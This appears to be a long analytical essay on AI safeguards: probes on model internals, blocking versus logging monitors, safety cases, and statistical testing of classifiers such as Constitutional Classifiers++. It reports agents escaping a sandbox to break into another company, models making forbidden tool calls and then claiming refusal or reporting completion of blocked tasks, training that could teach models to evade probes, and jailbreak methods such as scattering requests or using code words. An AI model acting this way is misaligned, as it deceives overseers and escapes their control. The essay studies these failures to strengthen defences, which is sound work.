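Most of the opposition to training on a model's internals is about keeping them as a test set. Critics replying to the post point out that if training on behaviour goes wrong, a developer can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. If the developer also trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, it may simply have become hidden, and the developer has nothing left to check. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody first proves that it hides misbehaviour,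 and thinks companies should instead have to prove that it doesn't.

The reply is that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. A new probe may work after the old one fails, and an activation oracle may work where every linear probe fails. The post's author also questions how much there is to lose, because they have yet to see a trustworthy lie detector and consider misuse probes the only important use of internals shown so far.

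Still, the post raises some concerns, mainly about retraining the probe regularly, say every 100 steps, while continuing to train the model against it. Each new probe finds the information wherever training has moved it, and the next round of training moves it again, so the model may end up with representations that no simple probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards to check the result.

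The two sides disagree more about who should have to run that check, and when, than about the check itself. A developer could train a model against one probe, then examine it with detectors that weren't used in training and were built with different data or methods. The post lists the results of such checks as unknown, including how much safer the reward method is than the loss method. One critic suspects the reward method is worse, because it might teach the model to evade probes in general rather than one in particular. Until a company has such results for its own model, it can't treat low scores on a probe it trained against as evidence of good behaviour.

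A more hopeful view is that training against internal signals removes crude deception early, before sophisticated deception can develop. But if sophisticated deception develops anyway, the developer will have lost the crude cases that would have served as a warning.

### What a blocked action leaves unknown

Blocking also prevents a company from collecting evidence, even when no training is involved. Just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, a company that refuses the engineer never learns what she would have done with the exploit. It can record outcomes only for the requests it allowed. If it later retrains the probe on the assumption that its refusals were right, it will train the old probe's mistakes into the new one.

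The company may lose more evidence when it blocks agents, because serious misbehaviour can build up over many steps. An agent might explore its surroundings, look through a store of software packages, find a flaw in it, use the flaw to contact other agents and then break into another company. If a monitor blocks the second step, the record will show only that an agent looked at packages.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an argument circulated that blocking monitors are a bad idea for now. The first reason given was that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so it is better to see what they will do while the consequences are limited. The second was that companies and governments respond to visible incidents but not to blocked attempts. The third was that a company that can contain a badly behaved model has less reason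 to fix it.

The argument comes with a pair of estimates, which are invented for illustration:

| | Blocking on | Blocking off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an incident that kills ten people | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Chance of discovering the misalignment, if the model could cause such an incident | 10% | 90% |

On these numbers, switching the monitor off leads to about one extra death per thousand deployments on average and makes discovery nine times as likely. If the incident could kill a million people and the probabilities stayed the same, it would lead to about 99 extra deaths per deployment. The case for switching the monitor off therefore depends heavily on the claim that current models can't do anything much worse than the incident assumed here, and by the same argument, blocking should be on once they can.

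One reply is that a company should prevent harm when it can, especially harm to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* gives the theft of a model's weights as an example of damage that later detection can't undo.

Opponents of blocking argue that a recorded attempt wouldn't be alarming enough, because without the break-in, a few OpenAI researchers would have stopped the test and told nobody. They may be right, but their objection is about disclosure, and a duty to report serious blocked attempts would address much of it without anyone having to be harmed.

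In any case, the September argument doesn't expect companies to switch their monitors off. Its practical proposal is to keep blocking and recover the lost evidence by simulation:

1. The monitor blocks an action as usual.
2. A classifier rates how severe the action was.
3. If the rating passes a threshold, the agent continues in a simulated environment, where a language model invents the tools' responses or people supervise the run.
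4. The company reports its method and the worst simulated outcomes in its safety assessments.

This compromise looks sensible, but it has weaknesses. The severity classifier has to recognise actions that look harmless but would have led to harm, and the same difficulty makes blocked actions hard to interpret. Investigating an incident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in can take weeks or months, so most of the work would have to be automated. The agent might also notice that the responses are invented and behave better because of it. Anthropic's steering experiment on Opus 4.6 did not rule this out. Good behaviour in the simulation therefore wouldn't prove that the block was unnecessary.

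### Observing and enforcing the same rule

Even without retraining, a model might behave differently once rules are enforced. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared the same rules with blocking on and off. The signal it used was agents' tool calls, which any outside program can see, rather than activations.

They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. The models had access to mock tools containing invented personal data, and the prompts tried to get them to retrieve data they weren't allowed to use. Each scenario ran in three modes:

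- unmonitored: no rules ran
- observe: the rules recorded violations but changed nothing that the model could see
- enforce: the rules blocked forbidden calls, returned a denial message and removed personal data from the tools' output

In every mode, the researchers counted a forbidden call when the model attempted it, before any block took effect. This let them compare attempts directly across modes. An operator could log attempts the same way.

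Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call in 20% of these interactions and the other models in 67% to 79%. Neither observation nor enforcement significantly changed how often models attempted one, and the change under enforcement was at most 4.5 percentage points. Enforcement did reduce leaks, where a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's answer. Leaks fell by 6 points for Claude and by up to 31 points for the Chinese model GLM-4.7.

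Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches violations without detectably deterring them. They add that their samples could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points, so a smaller deterrent effect remains possible.

A larger limitation of the design is that a model had no indication of the enforcement until the system denied one of its calls. By then the interaction already counted as containing a forbidden attempt, so the threat of a block could hardly have deterred that attempt. The experiment therefore shows that hidden enforcement leaves first attempts roughly unchanged, as one would expect. It provides little evidence about a model informed that the rules are active, and none about a model whose developers trained it on blocked episodes.

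Instructions did change what the models attempted. Telling them to verify that each action was authorised raised the share of interactions without a forbidden call for all six models, from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. But even with this instruction, a model made the forbidden call and then refused in its written answer in 219 cases. A monitor that read only the answers would have recorded those as successful refusals.

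One run suggests that expecting enforcement can encourage a model to attempt a prohibited action. In its reasoning, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production passwords and keys. The rules blocked these requests, which would have gone through in unmonitored mode. One run isn't enough to tell how common this is.

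What models do after a denial may matter more than whether they make the first attempt, but the study has only preliminary observations about it. Some models stopped, while others kept trying through different tools. In extreme cases, a model reported completing a task that the rules had blocked.

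## How the safety case changes

Before a company lets a probe withhold the security engineer's answer, somebody has to decide that the arrangement is safe enough. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power support decisions like this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases adopted the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which also refers to "a given application in a given environment".

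Moving a probe from a log to a blocking rule changes the application, even if nobody changes the probe's weights, so the company can't reuse the safety case it made for the log. Manheim and Homewood give a similar example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. That safety case fails when somebody uses the car to transport children, even though the car hasn't changed.

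### Two cases for one probe

A safety case has claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the claims to a conclusion. Suppose the engineer's company uses a service that has a probe for exploit requests. If the probe is a monitor, the provider has to support the conclusion that misuse will be noticed and acted on in time.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags most harmful requests | Staff can act only on cases that reach them | Miss rate on realistic attacks; close review of a random sample of unflagged traffic |
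| Staff reach the flags quickly | A flag at the bottom of a long queue is little better than a miss | Flags per day; time from flag to decision |
| Reviewers usually judge correctly | A wrongly dismissed flag ends the matter | Known cases planted in the queue |
| The response comes before most of the damage | Noticing an attack doesn't stop it | Timelines of past incidents; drills |

If the probe is a controller, the conclusion becomes "this harm will be prevented, and legitimate use will not be unacceptably obstructed."

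| Claim | New? | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe flags most harmful requests that the model would answer | Stricter | The model already refuses the others | Miss rate on requests that got past refusal |
| A flag stops the answer before harmful text reaches the user | New | A correct score prevents nothing if the software ignores it | Deliberate faults in the serving software |
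| A blocked user can't easily get the same help another way | New | A refusal tells an attacker to try again | Attack tests with rephrasing, splitting and many attempts |
| The probe rarely blocks legitimate users, whatever their work | New | A low average can hide a high rate among security engineers | False positive rates on real traffic, by group and by session |
| A wrongly blocked user can get the decision reversed | New | Nobody reviews the case first | Time to decide appeals; share of refusals overturned |
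| An outage of the check does acceptable harm | New | The software must withhold or release answers meanwhile | Outage records; cost estimates for each kind of harm |
| The score keeps its meaning once it decides | New | Attackers adapt, and later training may select for quiet activations | Repeated tests, some with detectors that played no part in training |

The share of attacks the company acts on in time is the product of the success rates at each step, so it can be much lower than the probe's detection rate. If the probe flags 95% of attacks, staff reach 90% of those flags quickly, they judge 90% of those correctly, and 80% of their responses come early enough, the company acts in time on about 62% of attacks.

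The safety case for a controller is easier to make in one respect, since it doesn't depend on quick or accurate reviewers. For harms as quick as the delivery of an exploit, a company can make only this case, because a monitor relies on reviewers, who can't act in time.

Monitors are better suited to slower harms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) introduces a monitoring system for the company's agents and tests it on a recording of July's break-in at Hugging Face. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system in this test alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay supports the claim that staff could have acted in time, but OpenAI already knew what had happened.

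A live case in September is more convincing. A model in training found a way onto the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case is much evidence about harms that take only a few minutes. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Its teams then had 30 minutes to show that a critical alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection without anyone breaking the procedure.

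The claims about legitimate users go beyond what most writers on safety cases ask for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, and Anthropic's sketches would ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A company could meet either standard by refusing every request, as Ray's calibrated judges did when they had too few violations to learn from. Blocking legitimate users can also be a safety problem, because the engineer's server stays vulnerable while she argues with the support desk.

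### When two safeguards fail together

A harmful request usually has to get past the model's own refusals before a detector matters. The expected number of successful attacks is

successes = attempts × p(refusal fails) × p(detector misses | refusal fails)

The last term is the detector's miss rate on attacks the model failed to refuse, and it can be much higher than the detector's overall miss rate.

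Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts and the model refuses 900. If the detector misses 5% of the remaining 100, five get through. But 50 get through if the inputs that defeat refusal also raise the detector's miss rate to 50%.

| | Detector misses 5% of the 100 | Detector misses 50% of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor: attacks that succeed | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor: successful attacks recorded | 95 | 50 |
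| Controller: attacks that succeed | 5 | 50 |

With a monitor alone, all 100 attacks succeed, and the company has at best a record of them. Dependence between the safeguards leaves gaps in that record. If the company uses a controller, the same dependence makes the harm ten times greater than if the safeguards were independent.

A company can easily overlook this if it tests the detector on all 1,000 attempts. Suppose the detector misses 5% of the 900 refused attempts, which is 45, and half of the 100 that get past refusal, which is 50. Its overall miss rate is then 9.5%. If the company applies that rate to the 100 attempts that get past refusal, it will forecast nine or ten successful attacks, when the true number is 50.

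Checking some of the traffic that the detector let through can reveal the mistake. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes to a further reviewer, according to NDTV Profit. A sample of this size would contain at least one attack about 92% of the time if 50 got through, but only about 23% of the time if five did. The check also works only if the reviewer recognises the attacks, and a reviewer with the same blind spot as the probe would miss them too.

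A probe that reads a model's activations may well fail in the same cases as the model. If an attacker disguises a request so well that the model doesn't represent it as an attack, the model won't refuse and the probe won't detect the attack. Other jailbreaks may leave the representation intact but stop it from leading to a refusal, in which case the probe can still detect the attack.

Kramár and colleagues' results on Gemini fit this distinction but don't prove it. The probe they selected missed few published jailbreaks, but it missed 42.46% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Basu and colleagues found a gap between a model's activations and its answers about medical hazards, which also fits the distinction, though their dataset probably exaggerates the gap.

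Shared training data can cause joint failures too. If developers use the same labelled examples to train refusals and the probe, both may fail on any kind of attack that the examples leave out. A model update may also weaken both at once.

Some designs reduce the overlap. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares Anthropic's probes, which read all of the model's layers for both the prompt and the answer, with Google DeepMind's, which read one middle layer for the prompt only. Extra layers give a probe more information, but it all comes from the guarded model. Covering the answer may help more. Even a well-disguised request is useful to an attacker only if it produces a working exploit, and the model may represent the exploit more clearly than it represented the request.

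A language model that reads the text can still have the same weakness as the probe. In the Gemini study, rewriting attacks as stories raised the probe's miss rate to 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 20.65%. If the two failed independently, about 8.8% of the rewritten attacks would get past both. If the probe missed everything that Flash missed, 20.65% would. The separate miss rates are consistent with either figure.

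The most direct evidence that the probe and refusal are independent is the probe's miss rate on attacks that have already defeated refusal, measured separately for each kind of attack. If this rate is close to the miss rate on refused attacks, the company has some reason to treat the two safeguards as independent for that kind. The company also needs to test against attackers who try to defeat both safeguards together, because a prompt optimised only against refusal may still trigger the probe, and an attacker who knows about the probe will try to evade it too. The extra time and attempts needed to defeat both, compared with refusal alone, indicate how much protection the probe adds.

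Developers can also disable one safeguard, for example by removing the direction associated with refusal, and check the probe's scores on harmful requests. If the scores fall sharply, the probe and the refusals probably rely on the same internal information. Steady scores would be weaker evidence that the two are independent, since real attackers change the prompt rather than the model.

A different name, a different team and two good averages wouldn't establish independence.

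### Shutdown systems and glucose sensors

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants keep the equipment that runs a process separate from the equipment that shuts it down in an emergency. IEC 61511, the international standard for these shutdown systems, calls for enough separation that a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't also disable the shutdown system. Engineers rate the shutdown system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't act when, say, the pressure becomes dangerous. The lowest safety level allows up to one failure in ten demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The specification must also state how many spurious trips, or needless shutdowns, are acceptable.

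These two errors correspond to a probe's misses and false positives. In the example above, the detector would meet the lowest level if it missed 5% of the attacks that defeat refusal, but no level if it missed 50%.

Glucose sensors are closer to a probe because the same reading can inform a person with diabetes, who then chooses an insulin dose, or control a system that doses automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration imposes "special controls", which are extra legal conditions for a type of device, on sensors that may feed such systems. For example, the manufacturer has to show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre are within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a blood measurement.

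In the manufacturer's study, the sensor must also never read above 180 when the matching blood measurement is below 70. A dosing system that trusted such a reading could give insulin to someone whose blood sugar was already too low. An average error rate could hide one such reading among thousands of good ones, just as a probe's average can hide how the probe affects security engineers.

Automatic control often works within stated limits. Manheim and Homewood mention flight guidance systems, which may operate only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and infusion pumps, which have dose ranges and flow rates. People monitor both continuously, but human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue still cause failures.

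The main weakness of these comparisons is that people adapt to a classifier. If a valve works in 95% of tests, a plant engineer can expect it to work in about 95% of emergencies, provided that the valve and the conditions stay the same. But an attacker who finds a wording that gets past a probe can reuse it in every later request, so the probe's miss rate on that attacker's requests may rise from 5% to nearly 100% without any part of the system breaking.

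A demand on a shutdown system is also much easier to recognise. A gauge shows when the pressure is too high, and a laboratory can check a glucose sensor against a blood sample, but no instrument measures what the engineer intends to do with her exploit. Manheim and Homewood use control theory to explain why general systems are difficult to limit. Control requires a known system and sufficient feedback, and they argue that nobody can design adequate limits when the context changes or the range of possible actions is open. That range is very open for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

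### What institutes and developers ask for

In *Safety Cases*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and describe open research questions about how to write and use them. A company can learn from the institute what a safety case should achieve, but it will have to work out some of the method itself.

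Manheim and Homewood think a developer has to argue that its methods of oversight and control are sufficient for the risk, and that pointing to a human in the loop doesn't show this. They want developers to document each method's timing and type, the risks it addresses, the people involved, the conditions it depends on, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it.

Filling in this form twice for the engineer's probe, once for each use, shows the change. When the probe is used only for a weekly review of scores, it counts as oversight after the event, and the main dangers are that reviewers miss an attack or find it too late. Once it can block an answer, it is technical control, which Manheim and Homewood say typically fails through gaps in the specification, faults in the control system and adversarial bypass. Their proposal separates detection from prevention most clearly among these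 proposals.

OpenAI has mostly set its requirements in terms of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have, before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In principle, a company could meet this standard with monitors, controllers or both.

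OpenAI became more specific after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

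The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's training guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Monitoring should have a low miss rate, and urgent alerts should reach a person on call and be able to pause the training run automatically. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the run should also pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews.

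OpenAI uses separate safeguards for prevention and detection. Containment should prevent an escape, and monitoring should detect one. The automatic pause makes this separation less clear, because it is part of monitoring but lets an alert stop a run. It also reverses what happens when people do nothing. In August, OpenAI's teams were expected to pause the activity themselves if they couldn't rule out a critical violation. Under the September guidelines, the software pauses the run unless somebody responds.

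Neither news account mentions a limit on needless pauses. Omitting one is defensible for training, because a false alarm wastes OpenAI's time and computing power but the run can resume afterwards. The guidelines don't cover deployment, but if a company applied them to its public service, it could satisfy every item without accounting for wrongful refusals, such as refusing an engineer's legitimate request.

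The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. One suggested change, especially important for controllers, would count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. Without such a rule, no incidents would be recorded if a controller blocked every attempt, and the company might take this as evidence that the model was well behaved.

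A safety case also needs revision when people using the model find failures that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who tried a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. Monitored use gave the company evidence it couldn't have had when it first judged the model.

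OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a defined capability threshold. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. A company could also meet a criterion based on monitoring without showing that it can stop what it detects.

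### Whether backup safeguards lighten the case

Some engineers will object that nobody relies on a probe alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection reduce dependence on any one. If one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. On this view, adding a controller to existing safeguards can only help, so the controller needs no stricter safety case than a monitor.

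This is largely right about harm. If the company changes nothing else, the detector in the example still stops 50 of the 100 remaining attacks. Blocking an agent can occasionally backfire, as shown by Ray's five attacks that succeeded only when a gate was present. The company can honestly claim that the probe reduces harm, which requires much less evidence than claiming that it prevents harm.

But a company that trusts its detector has a reason to relax its other safeguards. Suppose it believes the 5% miss rate and, to please security professionals, trains the model to refuse 800 of the 1,000 harmful attempts instead of 900. It expects ten of the remaining 200 to get through. If the detector actually misses half of them, 100 get through, as many as before the company installed it. Weakening the old safeguards therefore requires stronger evidence that the detector works than adding it to them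 does.

Backup safeguards also don't help legitimate users unless the safeguards must agree before the system blocks a request. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of attacks and flag 0.1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens to attacks and to 10 million harmless requests under different blocking rules.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
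|---|---|---|
| One check decides | 5% | 10,000 |
| Block if either check flags | 0.25% | About 20,000 |
| Block only if both checks flag | 9.75% | 10 |

Adding a check that can block a request by itself catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Requiring checks to agree before blocking reduces the number of harmless requests blocked but lets more attacks through. In real traffic, two cyber checks that must agree would block more harmless requests than they would if their errors were independent, because their false alarms overlap. A company can't cite its other layers as protection against both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests without saying whether one layer can block alone or several must agree.

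The objection works best for a signal with limited authority, such as the activation classifier in OpenAI's pause-and-check design for GPT-5.6. OpenAI needs to show that the classifier rarely misses an attack and that its pauses are tolerably short. Evidence that a refusal is justified has to come from the check that follows the pause, and from tests of the classifier and the check together.

OpenAI says that it evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is the right evaluation if testers attack the combination as a whole instead of multiplying the miss rates of its parts. But if a high enough probe score alone triggers a refusal, no other safeguard can correct a mistaken refusal before it reaches the engineer, so the company needs a controller's full safety case for the probe itself.

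## Testing a signal before and after it is given authority

A company can't collect all the evidence for a controller's safety case at once. Some comes from test sets, more comes from real traffic, and some is available only after the probe starts blocking requests. Engineers therefore give a new rule authority in stages. The table shows five of these stages for the probe that detects exploit requests.

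| Stage | What a flag does | What the stage can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nothing, since the requests come from a file | Errors on known attacks and known harmless requests | How common such requests are in real use |
| Shadow deployment | Adds a log entry; the user still gets the answer | Flag rate on real traffic, delays, crashes | How people react to a refusal |
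| Enforcement on a small share | Refuses the request for, say, 1% of users | Complaints, appeals, abandoned work | Much about attackers, who are too rare |
| Full enforcement | Refuses the request for everyone | How attackers adapt, slow changes in traffic | What refused users would have done |
| Withdrawal | Adds a log entry again | Whether the off switch works | Whether the rule would suit the next model |

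*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) calls the third stage canary deployment and describes increasing the share as long as early results are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after the operator has tested both monitoring and rollback (returning to an earlier version).

In shadow deployment, the probe logs flags without blocking anything, so reviewers can see what flagged users did with the answers they received. The number of flags overstates how many refusals enforcement would cause, because an agent's session may collect 40 flags when enforcement would have ended it at the first. The company should therefore count flagged sessions instead. It must also keep its existing safeguards running, because the new probe doesn't protect anyone yet.

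When the probe acts on only a small share of traffic, the company should select that share by user rather than by request. If the probe acts on a random 1% of requests, a refused attacker can send the same request again, and 99% of the time the probe won't act on it. Even with a fixed group of users, a 1% share of the 10 million exchanges in the earlier hypothetical would contain about 50 wrong refusals and one harmful request, so the company would learn something about legitimate users but almost nothing about attackers.

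### When to move on and when to go back

A company can reasonably move on to the next consequence once both error rates are low enough for it, even at the upper end of their 95% confidence intervals. This should hold for every group of users and every kind of attack that the company listed beforehand. How low the rates must be depends on the harm each error does, so a probe may be accurate enough to trigger a pause but not a refusal.

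The criterion for rolling back a signal should be easier to meet than the criterion for giving it authority. It should be enough that one listed error rate exceeds its limit in live use, or that a change such as new model weights makes the old evidence irrelevant. For a severe harm, rolling back should mean restoring the last version that passed, because only logging the signal would leave users' requests unchecked.

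The company should set these limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that set its limits in advance for software that monitors an AI agent for fabricated output. On the software's first production run in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. Under enforcement, the rule would have fired on that field every day. The team corrected the rule the same day, and the software then ran for the planned 26 days without firing.

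That is good evidence that the team removed one particular mistake. It is weaker evidence of a low error rate, since 26 days without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days. And if a detector never fires, its record gives no evidence of what it would catch.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a probe's true miss rate is p. The chance that it catches all of n independent harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the company needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

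n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The earlier figure of 6,000 harmless examples for a false positive rate below 0.05% comes from the same formula. Each error found in the test raises the number of cases required.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors seen | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1% | about 300 cases | about 470 | about 630 |
| False positive rate below 0.05% | about 6,000 cases | about 9,500 | about 12,600 |

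If the probe misses one of 300 attacks and the team retrains it on that attack, the team has to test it on new cases and can't just rerun the same 300 and report that it missed none.

The word "independent" is hard to satisfy with attacks. Imagine a test set of 300 prompts that red-teamers (people hired to attack a system in order to test it) made from ten jailbreaks, with 30 rewordings of each. If the probe recognises a jailbreak, it probably recognises most of the rewordings too. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a set is worth with

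effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of variants per attack. The correlation ρ is 0 if the results for variants are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Here m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 19 cases, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 14%. If ρ is 1, they are worth ten cases and the limit is 26%.

After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't give a miss rate for cyber attacks in general.

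Even 300 independent cases can't represent future attacks, because attackers look for whatever the test left out.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published tests of one probe-based system at several of these stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. The team responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, but it used 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

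The final system uses a linear probe to save most of that cost. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes and scores every exchange. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. Otherwise a specially trained version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both inputs are logits, the totals before σ turns them into a number between 0 and 1. Because the final score combines them, the probe can't trigger a refusal until the second classifier has run, but it can outweigh that classifier. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −2, the final score is 1.3. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse a request that the classifier alone would have allowed.

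Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the text as it appears. An exchange that ends with dangerous instructions may begin with a harmless greeting. The team's solution was to weight the training error at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (the sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where zₜ is the average logit over the latest 16 tokens. A greeting with z = −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a dangerous passage with z = 3, so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the greeting as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any passage that wrongly scores high.

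The offline tests used about 7,000 attack exchanges, written only by red-teamers whose work had never been in the training data. This sensibly keeps variants of one person's attack from appearing in both the training and test data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and combining it with the Haiku classifier did better. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes did with each other.

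The offline result has two limitations. The team chose the weights for combining classifiers on the same data it used to report the results, although equal weights did almost as well. It also cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, and Google's tests on Gemini showed that a probe that works on short prompts can fail badly on very long ones.

The shadow deployment ran on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its first version. The paper also compares the new system with three others the team built.

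| System | Computing cost (rebuilt earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is large, about 40-fold against the exchange classifier and eightfold against the two text classifiers. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it first looks. When the team rebuilt the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38% came before anyone added a probe. Both of the other designs without a probe refused fewer requests than the final one. (The four systems guarded three different Claude models, so even this comparison is rough.)

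### What the red-teaming established

The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons and could earn up to $35,000. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours, the red-teamers found one such attack on the final system, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

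One vulnerability is too few to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that this system is the most robust of the four. At the rate for the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one would not be unusual. Even at the earlier system's rate, the average would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results are consistent with a safer system and rule out a much worse one.

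Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. The bounty hunters found none that fully defeated the two text classifiers either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Those tools have since improved. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared an automated attack system with bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Cunningham and colleagues mainly measured robustness by how many serious vulnerabilities human red-teamers found per thousand attempts. That rate is weaker evidence of what an attacker with an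 automated system could find.

### What a flag rate on live traffic doesn't reveal

In the hypothetical service, 100 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful. Two detectors could each flag 5,000 exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05%, even if one flags 95 harmful exchanges and 4,905 harmless ones while the other flags only harmless ones.

A flag rate measures only how often the system would act. Reviewers have to label a sample of the flags to learn how often it would be right, and examine unflagged exchanges to learn what it misses. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. These are different measurements, though the numbers should be close because harmful requests are so rare.

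A low average rate of wrong flags can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose security engineers account for one in 1,000 exchanges in the hypothetical service, or 10,000 exchanges, and the probe wrongly flags 20% of them, or 2,000. If all other users together receive 3,000 wrong flags, the overall rate is still 0.05%, even though the service wrongly refuses one in five of the engineers' requests.

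If a probe wrongly flags penetration tests but only writes to a log, the errors mostly affect reviewers, who will soon learn to recognise these tests. Once the probe can refuse requests, the same errors disrupt penetration testers' daily work. Before allowing a probe to refuse requests, the company should therefore measure false positives separately by profession or topic, by language and by input length. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, a difference that isn't visible in the average of 0.05%.

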